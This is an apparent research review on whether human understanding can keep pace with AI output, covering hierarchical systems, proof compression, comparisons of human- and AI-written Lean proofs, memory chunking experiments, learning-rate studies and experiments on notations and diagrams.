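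Keeping up depends on what the person has already learned staying useful. If the machines rebuild the system from scratch at every doubling, the person has to learn all the layers each time, not just the new one. Suppose each layer takes b = 100 hours to learn, the system doubles every six months, and it starts out small enough to take no time to learn. The tenth version then takes 1,000 hours, a full six months of work, and the person falls behind from the eleventh on. The person still keeps up for about five years, while the system grows a thousandfold.

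People with a fixed capacity still fall behind if the effort of understanding grows as the square root of size, because that effort still doubles, only half as often. The lag formula applies with d twice as long, so a tenfold tutor gives people forty months instead of twenty. With the tenth root, it gives them more than sixteen years. In practice, a very small power of size might serve people about as well as a logarithm.

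The assumption is more plausible for finding things than for understanding them. Someone can find one name among a million in twenty steps without learning about the others. The path from top to bottom also has to pass through summaries, and a person who follows one path can't check what the summaries left out elsewhere.

### Share, amount and steering

Whether people are falling behind depends on what they are trying to keep up with. If the goal is for people to understand a steady share of all machine output, neither a fixed multiplier nor an improving explainer with a floor is enough, because in both cases the share eventually heads toward zero. If the effort of understanding grew only logarithmically with output, that would prevent the decline only if the output formed one well-organized whole, unlike a thousand unrelated theorems, and following any path through it counted as understanding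 it.

A constant-factor gain looks much better when measured by the absolute amount people understand. If machine output doubles every six months, then after five years with the tenfold tutor people follow about 1% of what machines produce, but they learn ten times as much per year as they did before. A student who wants to understand quantum mechanics loses nothing when a machine proves another million lemmas. For education and for the pleasure of knowing things, the absolute amount seems like the right measure, and by that measure a constant-factor gain is a great success.

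Steering means understanding enough to choose well between the plans that AI systems offer. A city council can choose between two bridge designs without checking the stress calculations, provided it knows what each bridge would cost, how much it would carry and how it might fail. As machine output grows, the understanding needed to choose well may stay the same, rise with the logarithm of that output, or rise in proportion to it. If it rises in proportion, steering is as hopeless as keeping up with the share. In the other two cases, people might manage with fairly modest help.

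Steering takes more than checking for errors. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, a talk to software engineers, Litt (2026) observes that AI agents write code faster than people can absorb it. Litt calls the usual reason for understanding the code anyway, that someone has to verify it, slightly incorrect. Even a program that passed every check might be the wrong one to build, and METR's finding that models design poor evaluations suggests that people still have something to add to such decisions. Litt recommends explanatory documents, quizzes and small interactive worlds for playing with how a system behaves, none of which requires reading every line of code.

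Making decisions from summaries is risky because some details matter more than others. A council that understands 99% of a bridge design may have missed the one joint that fails. The share of the material someone has covered is therefore a poor guide to whether they can make good decisions. It matters more whether the summaries reliably include the facts that would change the decision.

### Measurements that would tell the models apart

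The most direct measurement is the number of hours people need, with the best help available, to pass a transfer test on new material of constant difficulty, repeated every year with new learners. With a fixed multiplier, the hours would drop once and then stay flat. With a lasting growth-rate gain, they would keep falling by the same percentage each year. With an improving explainer that has a floor, they would fall as if growth were lasting, then level off. Given the numbers in the table, two yearly rounds after the baseline would probably mislead researchers, who would need about three to see the percentage decline slow.

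Researchers could find the floor on learning time sooner by recording what learners do hour by hour and seeing which activities take less time as the tools improve and which don't. A learner who needs 100 hours without help and 30 with it, and who spends 20 of those 30 working problems alone, is already close to the limit for that way of learning. The estimate would be wrong if a better explanation later reduced the number of problems the learner needed, so researchers need records from several generations of tools.

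Researchers could test whether learning time grows logarithmically with a system's size by varying the size and holding the help constant. They might give comparable groups programs of one, two, four and eight thousand lines, and record how many hours each group needs to be able to predict the effect of an unfamiliar change. Results of 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours would fit a logarithm, while 10, 20, 40 and 80 would mean that the time is proportional to size. The two patterns are identical for the first two sizes, so a study that tested only those sizes couldn't distinguish them. The changes would also have to be in random parts of the program, because otherwise learners could do well by studying only the path the explainer showed them.

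Researchers could test steering by asking people to choose between plans whose results the researchers know but the participants and the AI explainer don't. Some plans should contain a serious flaw that an ordinary summary would leave out. If people with AI explanations keep choosing well as the plans get larger, they can steer even while they understand a smaller share of each one. Comparing them with people who accept the AI's recommendation would show whether their understanding improves their choices.

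## What theory says about understanding complex systems in layers

The logarithmic model assumed that a person can follow one path down through a large system without reading the rest. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the classic account of systems that allow this. Simon argued that complex systems are usually hierarchies, in which parts make up modules and modules make up larger modules. He thought this was a major reason people can understand them.

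### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, those within each room are about equally warm after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

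For the first few hours, each room behaves almost independently of the others. After that, a room affects the others only through its overall temperature, so anyone studying the building can use one thermometer per room instead of one per cubicle. That reading summarizes the room and omits almost nothing that affects the others.

Simon says that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems have this structure, yet it is common in nature. He explains why with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, an unfinished assembly falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, so he loses very little. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things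 mostly have time to evolve only if they form through stable intermediate stages.

The story gives less reason to expect layers in what AI systems produce, because a program that can write a thousand-step argument without interruption has less need for stable units along the way. Simon also considers the possibility that the world looks hierarchical because people fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't, though he thinks the evolutionary explanation is at least half the truth.

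### One path through ten million parts

Suppose a machine has ten million parts, grouped seven to a module, with seven modules in each larger module, and so on up to the whole. Since log₇(10,000,000) is about 8.3, the machine needs nine levels. A reader looks over seven items at each level and opens one, so going from top to bottom means looking at 9 × 7 = 63 items. Doubling the number of parts adds log₇(2), or about a third of a level, which means two or three more items.

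Most people can't hold seven items in mind at once, but module size hardly matters. With four items per module, there are twelve levels, and the path through them passes 48 items.

This works only if the summaries are faithful, the links between branches are weak, and the answer lies on a single path. Errors in the summaries accumulate. If each summary has a 5% chance of omitting the fact the reader needs to choose the right branch, the reader gets through all nine levels correctly only 63% of the time. Reducing the chance to 1% raises this to 91%. A summary that is faithful for one question can also be useless for another. The average temperature of a room is enough to predict how heat will flow to the next room, but it won't show which cubicle has a broken heater.

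A hierarchical description can easily lose the links between branches. Simon compares it to a topical outline, which has no place for a detailed relation between a point in one chapter and a point in another. In his example of the economy, most industries depend heavily on only a few others, but consumers are an exception because they are closely tied to most industries. Ten million parts can form about 50 trillion pairs, so even if only one pair in a million had a strong link, there would be 50 million links to consider.

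Researchers can check this condition in mathematics, because a proof assistant records which results each proof uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps these links in mathlib, the main library of human-written mathematics for the proof assistant Lean. The library had about 308,000 entries and 8.4 million links. Just over half of the links crossed between namespaces, the named groups into which contributors sort the entries, so a reader following an argument will often have to leave the namespace where it began. Lean had inserted 74% of the links automatically, and these don't appear in the text that a person would read. Groups that the researchers computed from the links also matched the human groupings rather poorly.

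Mathlib may still be readable in layers, because Li and colleagues counted links without measuring how much a reader needs to know about what each one leads to. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the example of the real numbers. Mathlib builds them from sequences of ever closer approximations, but proofs outside a few files use only their general properties, such as the rules of arithmetic. Contributors could therefore replace the construction without disturbing most of the library. Even thousands of links of this kind may do little to stop a reader from understanding mathlib in layers.

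The single-path condition fails when a reader must be sure that no part misbehaves. A mechanic can trace squealing brakes to their cause along one path, but an inspector certifying the whole machine must open every module. Ten million parts grouped in sevens make about 1.7 million modules, which would take more than nine years to inspect at one module a minute, eight hours a day, every day. The work now doubles when the machine doubles, rather than growing logarithmically, so a faster reader gains only the fixed delay calculated earlier.

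Sampling helps with common faults. An inspector who opens 10,000 modules at random will almost certainly find a fault that affects one module in a thousand, but has only about a 0.6% chance of finding a fault that affects only one module. Software can check every module if someone can define misbehavior precisely enough to write it down.

### How much a lemma can save

Where layers work, they can save far more than a constant factor. Logicians have proved this for lemmas, which are intermediate results that a proof establishes once and can then use repeatedly. They call the step that brings in a lemma a cut. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that anyone can mechanically rewrite a proof in standard logic to remove its cuts. Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, explain that this makes the proof enormously longer. They add that people can understand some statements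 only if they allow themselves lemmas.

A small case from *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014), which can be pictured with dominoes, shows how lemmas shorten a proof. Suppose the first domino falls, and each falling domino knocks over the next. Without lemmas, the shortest proof that the domino about a billion places along will fall applies this rule about a billion times. With lemmas, one first proves that any falling domino brings down the one two places on. Using that lemma twice proves the same for four places, using the new lemma twice proves it for eight, and thirty lemmas reach 2³⁰, just over a billion. In general, proving that the domino 2ⁿ places along will fall takes about n steps with lemmas, instead of about 2ⁿ without them.

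Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov found sequences of theorems for which the saving grows much faster. Logicians describe this growth with towers of exponentials. A tower of four 2s, or 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, is 65,536, and a tower of five has almost 20,000 digits. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) restates the result that, for theorem number i in the sequence, some tower of fixed height with i at the top bounds the size of the proof with lemmas, but no such tower bounds the size of the shortest proof without them.

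The philosopher George Boolos gave a specific example in "A Curious Inference", which has five axioms and a conclusion that follows from them. According to *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), a lemma-free proof in first-order logic needs a number of steps comparable to f(5,5), where f is the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows any exponential tower of fixed height. Nobody could write down a proof that long. But Boolos also gave a short proof in second-order logic, which Benzmüller and Brown later checked with two proof assistants.

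This saving needs a richer language as well as lemmas. First-order logic can make statements about all objects, and second-order logic can also make them about all properties of objects. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that the lemma Boolos needed is about properties, so first-order logic cannot state it. This is probably the best theoretical support for the hope that a new notation could make some ideas reachable in practice for the first time.

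No theorem, then, limits the gain from abstraction to a constant factor. However, these results compare proofs that use lemmas with proofs that don't. Mathematicians have used lemmas since antiquity, so they already have much of the saving, and the theorems don't establish how much more an AI system could find. The theorems also measure length rather than difficulty. A ten-line proof that uses an unfamiliar concept may take longer to understand than ten pages of familiar steps.

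### Most objects have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of digits have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n binary digits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten digits shorter than that. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

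Simon makes the same point about structures in general. He describes a square array of 64 letters with only 35 symbols by naming the blocks that repeat. If nothing in a structure repeats or can be inferred from the rest, he says, no description of it is simpler than the structure itself.

Proofs aren't random strings, so this counting argument doesn't apply to them directly. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example, a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables that no combination of values meets in full. For a typical list of this sort, complexity theorists believe that any proof that none works has to check more or less every combination. With 100 variables, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations. On standard assumptions about computation, no system of definitions could shorten such proofs very much. An AI system that proved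 a theorem this way could explain only that every alternative had failed.

A short program may not help a reader much. Aksenov and colleagues note that a short program can compute the digits of π, but nobody knows of repeated patterns in those digits that a reader could name and work with by name. Explaining something in layers requires compression that uses such patterns, which is more restrictive than compression into a short program.

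In their mathematical model, the gain from names depends on whether the order of symbols matters. If only the number of symbols matters, as with tally marks, names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on are enough for an exponential gain, which is why eight digits can replace ten million marks. If order matters and any sequence of symbols can occur, better vocabulary gives at most a constant-factor gain. Even if the number of available names grows as a power of the sequence's length, s names and symbols can cover all sequences only up to a length that is some fixed multiple of s.

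Mathlib looks much more like the tally marks. Aksenov and colleagues measured each entry's length as written and its length after replacing every reference with what it stands for, down to basic symbols. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of references, and the longest entry reached about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Yet the typical entry as written stayed between about 50 and 120 words and symbols, whether it sat near the bottom or 300 layers up. One entry written with seven words and symbols expands to 10⁴⁸ symbols.

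These figures show that people can build very tall structures out of short pieces, but a newcomer may still be unable to read the 300th layer, because each short entry makes sense only to someone who knows the terms in it. Mathlib is also not a fair sample of all possible proofs, since it contains the mathematics that people managed to find and wanted to keep. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts this human part of mathematics, where exponential compression is common, with formal mathematics as a whole, where complexity theory generally allows much less. Within the human part, self-contained sets of reusable lemmas seem harder to achieve in analysis, which deals with limits and continuous change, than in algebra.

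### Do AI-written proofs have layers?

AI systems can find proofs outside the mathematics people have explored. Even within it, they may write a proof without naming the pieces a reader could reuse. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, investigated the second possibility by comparing mathlib with 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. The study also included two human research projects and three smaller sets of AI proofs. The main comparison covered about 143,000 proofs from mathlib and 26,000 from the OpenAI projects, each with at least ten steps.

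Aryal analyzed the full derivation that Lean checks, rather than the text the proof's author typed. For each proof, a program first removed every intermediate claim by copying its justification into each place that used it, producing a lemma-free version, as in Gentzen's theorem. The program then found identical pieces in that version and named each one if doing so shortened the proof. Aryal treated the resulting saving as the compression available and compared it with the saving from the proof author's own claims, counting only the claims that saved space.

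The proofs in Mathlib had realized 73% of the available compression, compared with 31% for OpenAI's proofs. Part of this gap comes from automation, which means using commands that tell Lean to fill in part of a proof. The steps that Lean fills in are repetitive, and an author can't name pieces inside them. Among proofs without automation, the figures were 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI. The table also includes the human research projects and the largest of the other AI sets, a sphere-packing proof by Math Inc's system Gauss.

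| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | Sphere packing (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available compression realized, all proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| The same, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |
| Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Purpose alone doesn't seem to explain the gap between mathlib, a polished reference library, and OpenAI's projects, which aim at particular results. The human research projects also aim at particular results, and among proofs without automation they come close to mathlib. However, this comparison includes only two human projects.

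The last row of the table concerns intermediate claims that don't shorten a proof. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, removing all the intermediate claims would make the proof shorter. Almost all of the excess length comes from claims that the proof uses exactly once. Such a claim saves no space, but it could still help a reader by marking a place to stop and check. About three-quarters of mathlib's intermediate claims are also used only once, and Aryal thinks they help organize the proof. The 40% figure is therefore good evidence that these proofs are longer than they need to be, but weaker evidence that they explain poorly.

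Several of Aryal's first impressions did not hold up. OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's mostly because they call more automation. Once Aryal set automation aside, they no longer seemed to contain more avoidable repetition among their own claims. Unused assumptions were just as common in the human research projects as in OpenAI's. OpenAI appeared to gain more than mathlib from lemmas shared across a whole project when the comparison covered the first 67 OpenAI projects, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with 94.

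Aryal also checked the measuring software against theorems that its results had to obey. One check failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it covered, which exposed errors in how the program read some claims. After the corrections, the check passed in every case. The differences in style the study found, such as which kinds of steps the proofs favor, also shrank but didn't disappear when Aryal controlled for automation.

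The percentages are shares of a saving that is usually small. Intermediate claims make the average mathlib proof, as written, about 1% shorter than it would be without them, and the average OpenAI proof about 2.5% longer. A few mathlib proofs would be at least 2³⁰⁰ times as long without them, but most real proofs are nowhere near Boolos's examples. Most of the compression that Aksenov and colleagues found must therefore come from references between entries, which Aryal's main measure doesn't cover. That measure also counts only identical repeats. A mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that applies to many different cases, and the program doesn't detect when two different-looking arguments are instances of one idea.

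Asher and Pellegrino compared mathlib and two smaller human-written libraries with four AI-generated ones. The AI-generated proofs contained 0.8 to 3.2 intermediate claims per theorem, against 0.2 to 0.6 in the human-written ones. Other proofs cannot use a claim stated inside a proof, so a fact that could have become a shared layer is available only in that proof. The AI-generated libraries also marked 14% to 37% of their entries as private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with at most about 4% in the human-written libraries.

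Some of this difference comes from what the libraries are for. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, which have about 0.9 intermediate claims per theorem, much like the AI-generated libraries. But only 3% of the archive's entries are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in the share of private entries. Reuse differed less consistently between human and AI libraries. Two of the AI-generated libraries had half or more of their text in entries used exactly once, but the other two were in the same range as the smaller human-written libraries. Mathlib had the deepest layering, with a typical theorem resting on a chain of 15 references within its own subject area, compared with three to nine in the other six libraries, both human and AI.

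Age may also explain part of the gap. The other libraries are younger than Mathlib, whose contributors have spent years breaking up long proofs, generalizing lemmas and moving them to where others can find them. AI systems can do some of this work. According to Aryal, a model called ProofOptimizer more than halves the length of AI-written proofs on competition problems. Finding a general lemma that many proofs could share is harder, and neither study tested whether shortening proofs or finding shared lemmas helps people understand more.

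## Memory experiments on what practice can and cannot expand

Reading the upper layers of mathlib requires knowing many chunks. Psychologists have measured how many chunks people can use at once, how much one chunk can hold, and roughly how much practice it takes to learn one.

### Seven items or four

George Miller's 1956 figure of about seven items describes performance on tasks such as memory span. An experimenter reads out a list, the person repeats it in order, and the span is the length the person gets right half the time. Chase and Ericsson (1980) point out in *Skilled Memory* that this measure is generous, because the number of items people can hold almost every time is closer to three or four.

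Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and reached much the same figure, three to five chunks. In Cowan's view, Miller had offered seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan suggests that the two figures differ because attention holds only a few things, but other kinds of storage, such as memory of the last sounds heard, can briefly keep a little more.

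### Chess on real and random boards

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied how experts get around this limit. A chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, then tried to rebuild them from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

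They then repeated the test with the pieces scattered at random. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. So his advantage on real positions came from seeing familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw single pieces, not from a better memory in general. He also wasn't simply remembering whole games. In a further test he recognized four of nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%).

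The finding of "no advantage" came from only three players and was slightly too strong. Later experiments found that strong players usually have a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.

Chase and Simon used pauses to work out where one chunk ended and the next began. Players tended to place related pieces, such as a pawn and the piece defending it, within two seconds of each other, and usually paused longer between unrelated pieces. Chase and Simon proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which is essentially the pointer idea that Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan put forward decades later.

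### How one student remembered eighty digits

The chess master had already learned his chunks when the experiment began, but in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) watched someone acquire them. Over more than 230 hours of practice, an undergraduate with an average memory, whom they called SF, raised his digit span from 7 to 79. *Skilled Memory* gives a fuller account of his training.

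SF practiced for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. An experimenter read him random digits, one per second. If he repeated the list correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one shorter. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. SF was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times.

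Suppose the list begins 3 4 9 2 1 9 4 3 8 9 6, which joins three of the codes he reported.

SF groups the first four digits, 3492. After hearing the 3 and 4, he already knows they can begin a running time, probably for the mile. The 9 and 2 complete it as 3:49.2, close to the world record. While he works this out, the next digits are arriving, and he holds them briefly by their sound. He then remembers them as 1943, a year in the Second World War. The last group, 896, can't be a time because no time has 96 seconds, so he remembers it as 89.6, the age of a very old man.

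By now 3492 has left his working memory. He can find it again because he gave each group of digits a place in a plan he had learned beforehand, such as "first group in the first cluster". At recall he goes to that place, finds a near-record mile, and gets the digits back from the time. Chase and Ericsson call such a plan a retrieval structure. People who memorize a shopping list by imagining each item in a different room of their house also use one.

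Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by choosing which digits SF had to remember. When they gave him lists that he couldn't turn into running times, his span on the session's first list fell almost to what it had been before he practiced. His average over the rest of that session fell only about 20%, because he found workarounds, such as treating 564 as 5:64 and converting it to 6:04. When every group of digits made a good running time, his average rose by 27%. In another test, SF had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling the list. He forgot little except the last group, the only one he was still holding by repetition.

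His working memory doesn't seem to have grown. He never coded more than five digits as one group, and he couldn't keep more than about four groups in order. When he reached that second limit, he combined the groups into clusters, and later the clusters into larger clusters. At 80 digits he was using 22 groups. After three months of practice with digits, his span for consonants was still about six.

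SF's progress also bears on whether learning compounds. His span was about 16 digits after some 40 sessions, about 32 after 100, and about 80 after 250 hours. The first doubling took about 40 sessions and the second about 60, and percentage growth slowed further after that. He gained one digit every three to five sessions throughout. If practice had produced a lasting gain in his growth rate, each doubling would have taken no longer than the one before. But this was one person doing one task, and remembering one list of random digits doesn't help anyone understand the next.

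### Two theories of expert memory

In 1995 Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch extended the idea of retrieval structures from memorizing digits to skilled work in general. They used the term long-term working memory for an expert's trained ability to store information in long-term memory during a task and retrieve it quickly. Working memory then needs to hold only a few cues for retrieving the rest. In ordinary reading, one of their examples, someone interrupted in the middle of a story can usually continue following it afterward, although the interruption has filled working memory with something else.

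Gobet and Simon proposed a rival account, template theory, the following year. In this theory, a chunk that a player meets very often grows into a template with a fixed core and some variable slots. A master who recognizes a common opening gets a dozen pieces at once from the core, then quickly fills the slots with whatever is unusual about the game. Building a new template takes much longer.

A distracting task before recall does little harm to a master's memory of a position. This troubled Chase and Simon's original proposal, because the task should destroy most of the memory if the master's only record is a few labels in working memory. Both newer theories explain the finding by proposing that experts store something in long-term memory within seconds.

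Memory for random chess positions helps to separate long-term working memory from template theory. Masters have only a small lead on random positions, though a structure in which they could file any piece on any square should help them a good deal there too. Results from very short exposures are also hard to explain with long-term working memory, because there is little time to file anything, whereas recognizing a familiar pattern is almost immediate. When masters rebuilt positions on a computer screen, they mostly used no more than three chunks, some of them very large, as template theory predicts.

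Gobet's *Expert Memory* compares four theories on evidence of this kind and finds that template theory does best. Template theory is Gobet's own, so he is not a neutral judge, and Ericsson and Kintsch, who proposed one of the other theories, objected that he had tested a more generic retrieval structure than the one they meant. The dispute matters less for explanation than for chess, because neither theory gives experts extra memory capacity for material unlike what they have practiced. A number theorist's trained memory may be of little use for a proof built from concepts new to number theorists.

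### How long a chunk takes to learn

Researchers who simulate chess memory usually assume that storing one new chunk takes about eight seconds. Simon and Gilmartin used a simulation of this kind in 1973 to estimate that a master needs around 50,000 chunks. Storing that many at eight seconds each would take only 111 hours.

Becoming a chess master takes far longer than 111 hours. Ericsson estimated that high-level expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice, which is ninety times as long and works out at 12 minutes per chunk. Players spend some of the extra time on other things, such as learning to calculate ahead. They also spend some of it relearning what they have forgotten and sitting through games that contain little new. Better teaching could plausibly cut the time spent on such games a great deal, but it's less clear what it could do about forgetting.

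The figure of 50,000 is uncertain. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought it far too high, because a player who could recognize a pattern anywhere on the board would need to store it only once. But strong players' recall gets worse when experimenters show them a mirror image of a real position, which keeps the relations between the pieces and changes only the squares they stand on. Players therefore seem to learn many of these patterns separately for each location on the board. This takes more work than learning each pattern once, and a notation that made the common pattern obvious might in principle save some of that work.

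### Different starting points, similar rates

Classroom software measures learning speed more directly because it records every attempt. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1.3 million attempts by 6,946 learners. Their 27 datasets came from mathematics, science and language courses, from late elementary school to college. Earlier researchers had divided each course into small skills, such as multiplying before subtracting in 30 − 2 × 8. After each attempt, the software gave feedback and, if necessary, showed the right answer.

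They modeled a student's chance p of getting a skill right on the first try, after T earlier attempts at it, as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · T

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the learning rate. Each is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the student and one for the skill. The left-hand side is the log odds, which turns a learning curve that flattens as it nears 100% into a straight line.

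After lectures and reading, the typical student started at about 65% correct. Each attempt added roughly two percentage points, so it took about seven attempts to reach 80%, which Koedinger and colleagues counted as mastery. Starting points varied a great deal. A student at the 25th percentile began at 55% and needed about 13 attempts, while one at the 75th began at 75% and needed fewer than four. The researchers had also hoped to find out what made fast learners fast, but learning rates hardly differed. When they ranked students by learning rate instead, a student at the 25th percentile needed 7.9 attempts and one at the 75th needed 6.9.

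Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 users of MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They warned that the model is new and that some of its estimates were oddly imprecise. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* offers some laboratory support, although learning movements is very different from learning algebra. It reports no stable differences in how quickly people pick up sequences of movements without trying to, even though the same task showed clear differences in their working memory.

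Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates differ more than the word "astonishing" implies. Koedinger and colleagues' own figures give this some support. Students at the upper quartile of learning rate gained 2.56 percentage points per attempt and those at the lower quartile gained 1.70, so the faster students improved about 1.5 times as fast.

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. They refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and found that some students had practiced a skill five times and others three hundred. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, even on the log-odds scale. A straight line fitted to five early attempts will therefore be steep, while one fitted to three hundred will be nearly flat, whoever the student is. The long sequences also dominate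 the results. In one online college course, 16% of the practice sequences supplied 80% of the data.

Lee and colleagues then kept only the first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was feasible, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting levels barely changed. In nine datasets they could also fit the short sequences separately. For one high-school geometry course, those fits imply that a student one standard deviation above average improves about three times as fast as one who is one standard deviation below.

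They don't conclude that students really differ this much, because the short sequences are a selected sample too. Many tutoring programs stop giving practice once a student has mastered a skill, so quick learners leave short sequences. Simpson and colleagues' replication can't settle the question, because it used the same model on the same kind of data. Students' starting levels do seem to differ a lot, but how much their learning rates differ is an open question.

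### What better material could change

Even if the regularity holds, it doesn't set a limit on how fast people can learn. Koedinger and colleagues compared different people using the same material, and they say that better instruction can greatly increase learning. In their data, learning rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students. Simpson and colleagues found that the average MATHia student improved three times as fast per attempt on one geometry topic as on another. How fast people learn may depend much more on the material, and on how a course divides it up, than on the person.

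The model would also miss some of the benefit of a good explanation because, as Skycak points out, it ignores how much students learn from the lesson before practice begins. A student who learns a lot from a lecture just appears to start at a higher level. Students who started high needed about ten fewer attempts per skill than those who started low, so better explanations could help a lot. But once a student can start every skill at 80%, there is nothing more to gain this way, at least by the model's definition of mastery.

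Chase and Ericsson came close to testing what happens when someone is given a good representation ready-made. They taught SF's whole system to a second long-distance runner. After about 75 hours of practice, his span was slightly longer than SF's had been at the same point, which was about 25 digits. He still needed nearly as much practice as SF, even though he didn't have to invent the system. Another volunteer, who never found a code, gave up after a couple of weeks with little progress. That volunteer was also poorly motivated, so the comparison is rough, but the code seems to have made improvement possible without speeding it up much.

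*Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), by Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues at Campus AI, used material designed by an AI system, which none of the studies above did. The company's app divides a student's own notes into small skills and writes exercises for each one. Teachers who checked 446 of the exercises rated 86.5% good and 2.2% factually wrong. Among 7,161 students, the median number of attempts needed to reach 80% was 7.22. The comparable figure from Koedinger and colleagues was 6.54. Students' starting levels again varied much more than their learning rates.

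Beauchesne and colleagues call the two figures comparable, but their students started higher, at about 71% correct instead of 66%, and so had less to learn. They improved about a quarter more slowly per attempt on the log-odds scale. The AI may not be the cause, because the subjects and question types were different and the study had no control group. The study also didn't test transfer or what students remembered later. It does show that AI can produce personalized practice cheaply without obviously making it ineffective, but it provides no evidence that people need fewer attempts when an AI writes the exercises.

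AI-designed representations might still help by putting more into each chunk. If each new chunk held twice as much as the last but took no more practice to learn, the growth rate would rise, as layered systems allow in theory.

Whether it happens depends on whether chunks built from other chunks take longer to learn, and none of these experiments followed learners through enough levels of chunks to find out. SF's experience is a small reason for caution, because his progress stalled at about 18 digits until he thought of grouping his groups, and stalled again later until he added another level.

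## Experiments on notations, diagrams and interactive displays

Learning a new chunk takes practice, but a well-chosen notation or diagram can make a problem easier almost at once by changing what a person has to look for and remember. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) explain how this can happen even when the notation adds no facts. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything that can be inferred from either one can be inferred from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from either one is quick and easy to infer from the other.

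### Same facts, different amounts of work

Roman and Arabic numerals are informationally equivalent, since anyone who knows both can convert LXXIII to 73 and back. Multiplying 73 by 27 in Arabic numerals takes four products of single digits. The position of each digit shows whether a product counts as units, tens or hundreds, and the total is 1,971. The same method takes thirty products for LXXIII × XXVII, because it multiplies each of six symbols by each of five. Written out, those products contain 32 symbols (two Ds, six Cs, five Ls, ten Xs, three Vs and six Is), which the person still has to combine into larger ones to reach MCMLXXI.

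Arabic numerals also have a drawback, because their users must first memorize a multiplication table. Larkin and Simon argue more generally that a representation helps only people who have learned the procedures that go with it. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but a student who can't yet make inferences from a diagram will find it largely useless.

Larkin and Simon's example is a problem about three pulleys, two weights and some ropes. They wrote it out as a list of 25 items, such as which weight hangs from which rope, and counted how many times a simple problem solver would have to look at an item. The solution takes seven inferences, but the solver looks at items 138 times because the facts needed for each step are scattered through the list. Confirming that a weight hangs from only one rope, for example, means going through the whole list. In a diagram,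 the facts for each step are next to each other, so the solver hardly has to search.

These counts come from a model that searches in a fixed, inefficient way, and a real reader would probably do better with the list than the model does. But both versions need the same seven inferences, so the diagram saves work only by removing the searching between them.

### Rules built into coffee cups

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested people on three versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves three objects of different sizes among three places, one at a time. The player may move only the largest object in a place, and only to a place where it will be the largest.

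Eighteen students played all three versions in random order. In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and the students had to remember all three rules. In another they were doughnuts stacked on poles with the largest on top, so the students couldn't take a smaller one before a larger one. The last version used full cups of coffee. The students couldn't move a cup with another on top of it, and putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so they had to remember only the rule about moving one cup at a time.

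*The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) gives the averages for what is evidently the same experiment.

| | Oranges | Doughnuts | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to remember | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to solve | 131 seconds | 83 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Moves (seven are enough) | 19.7 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
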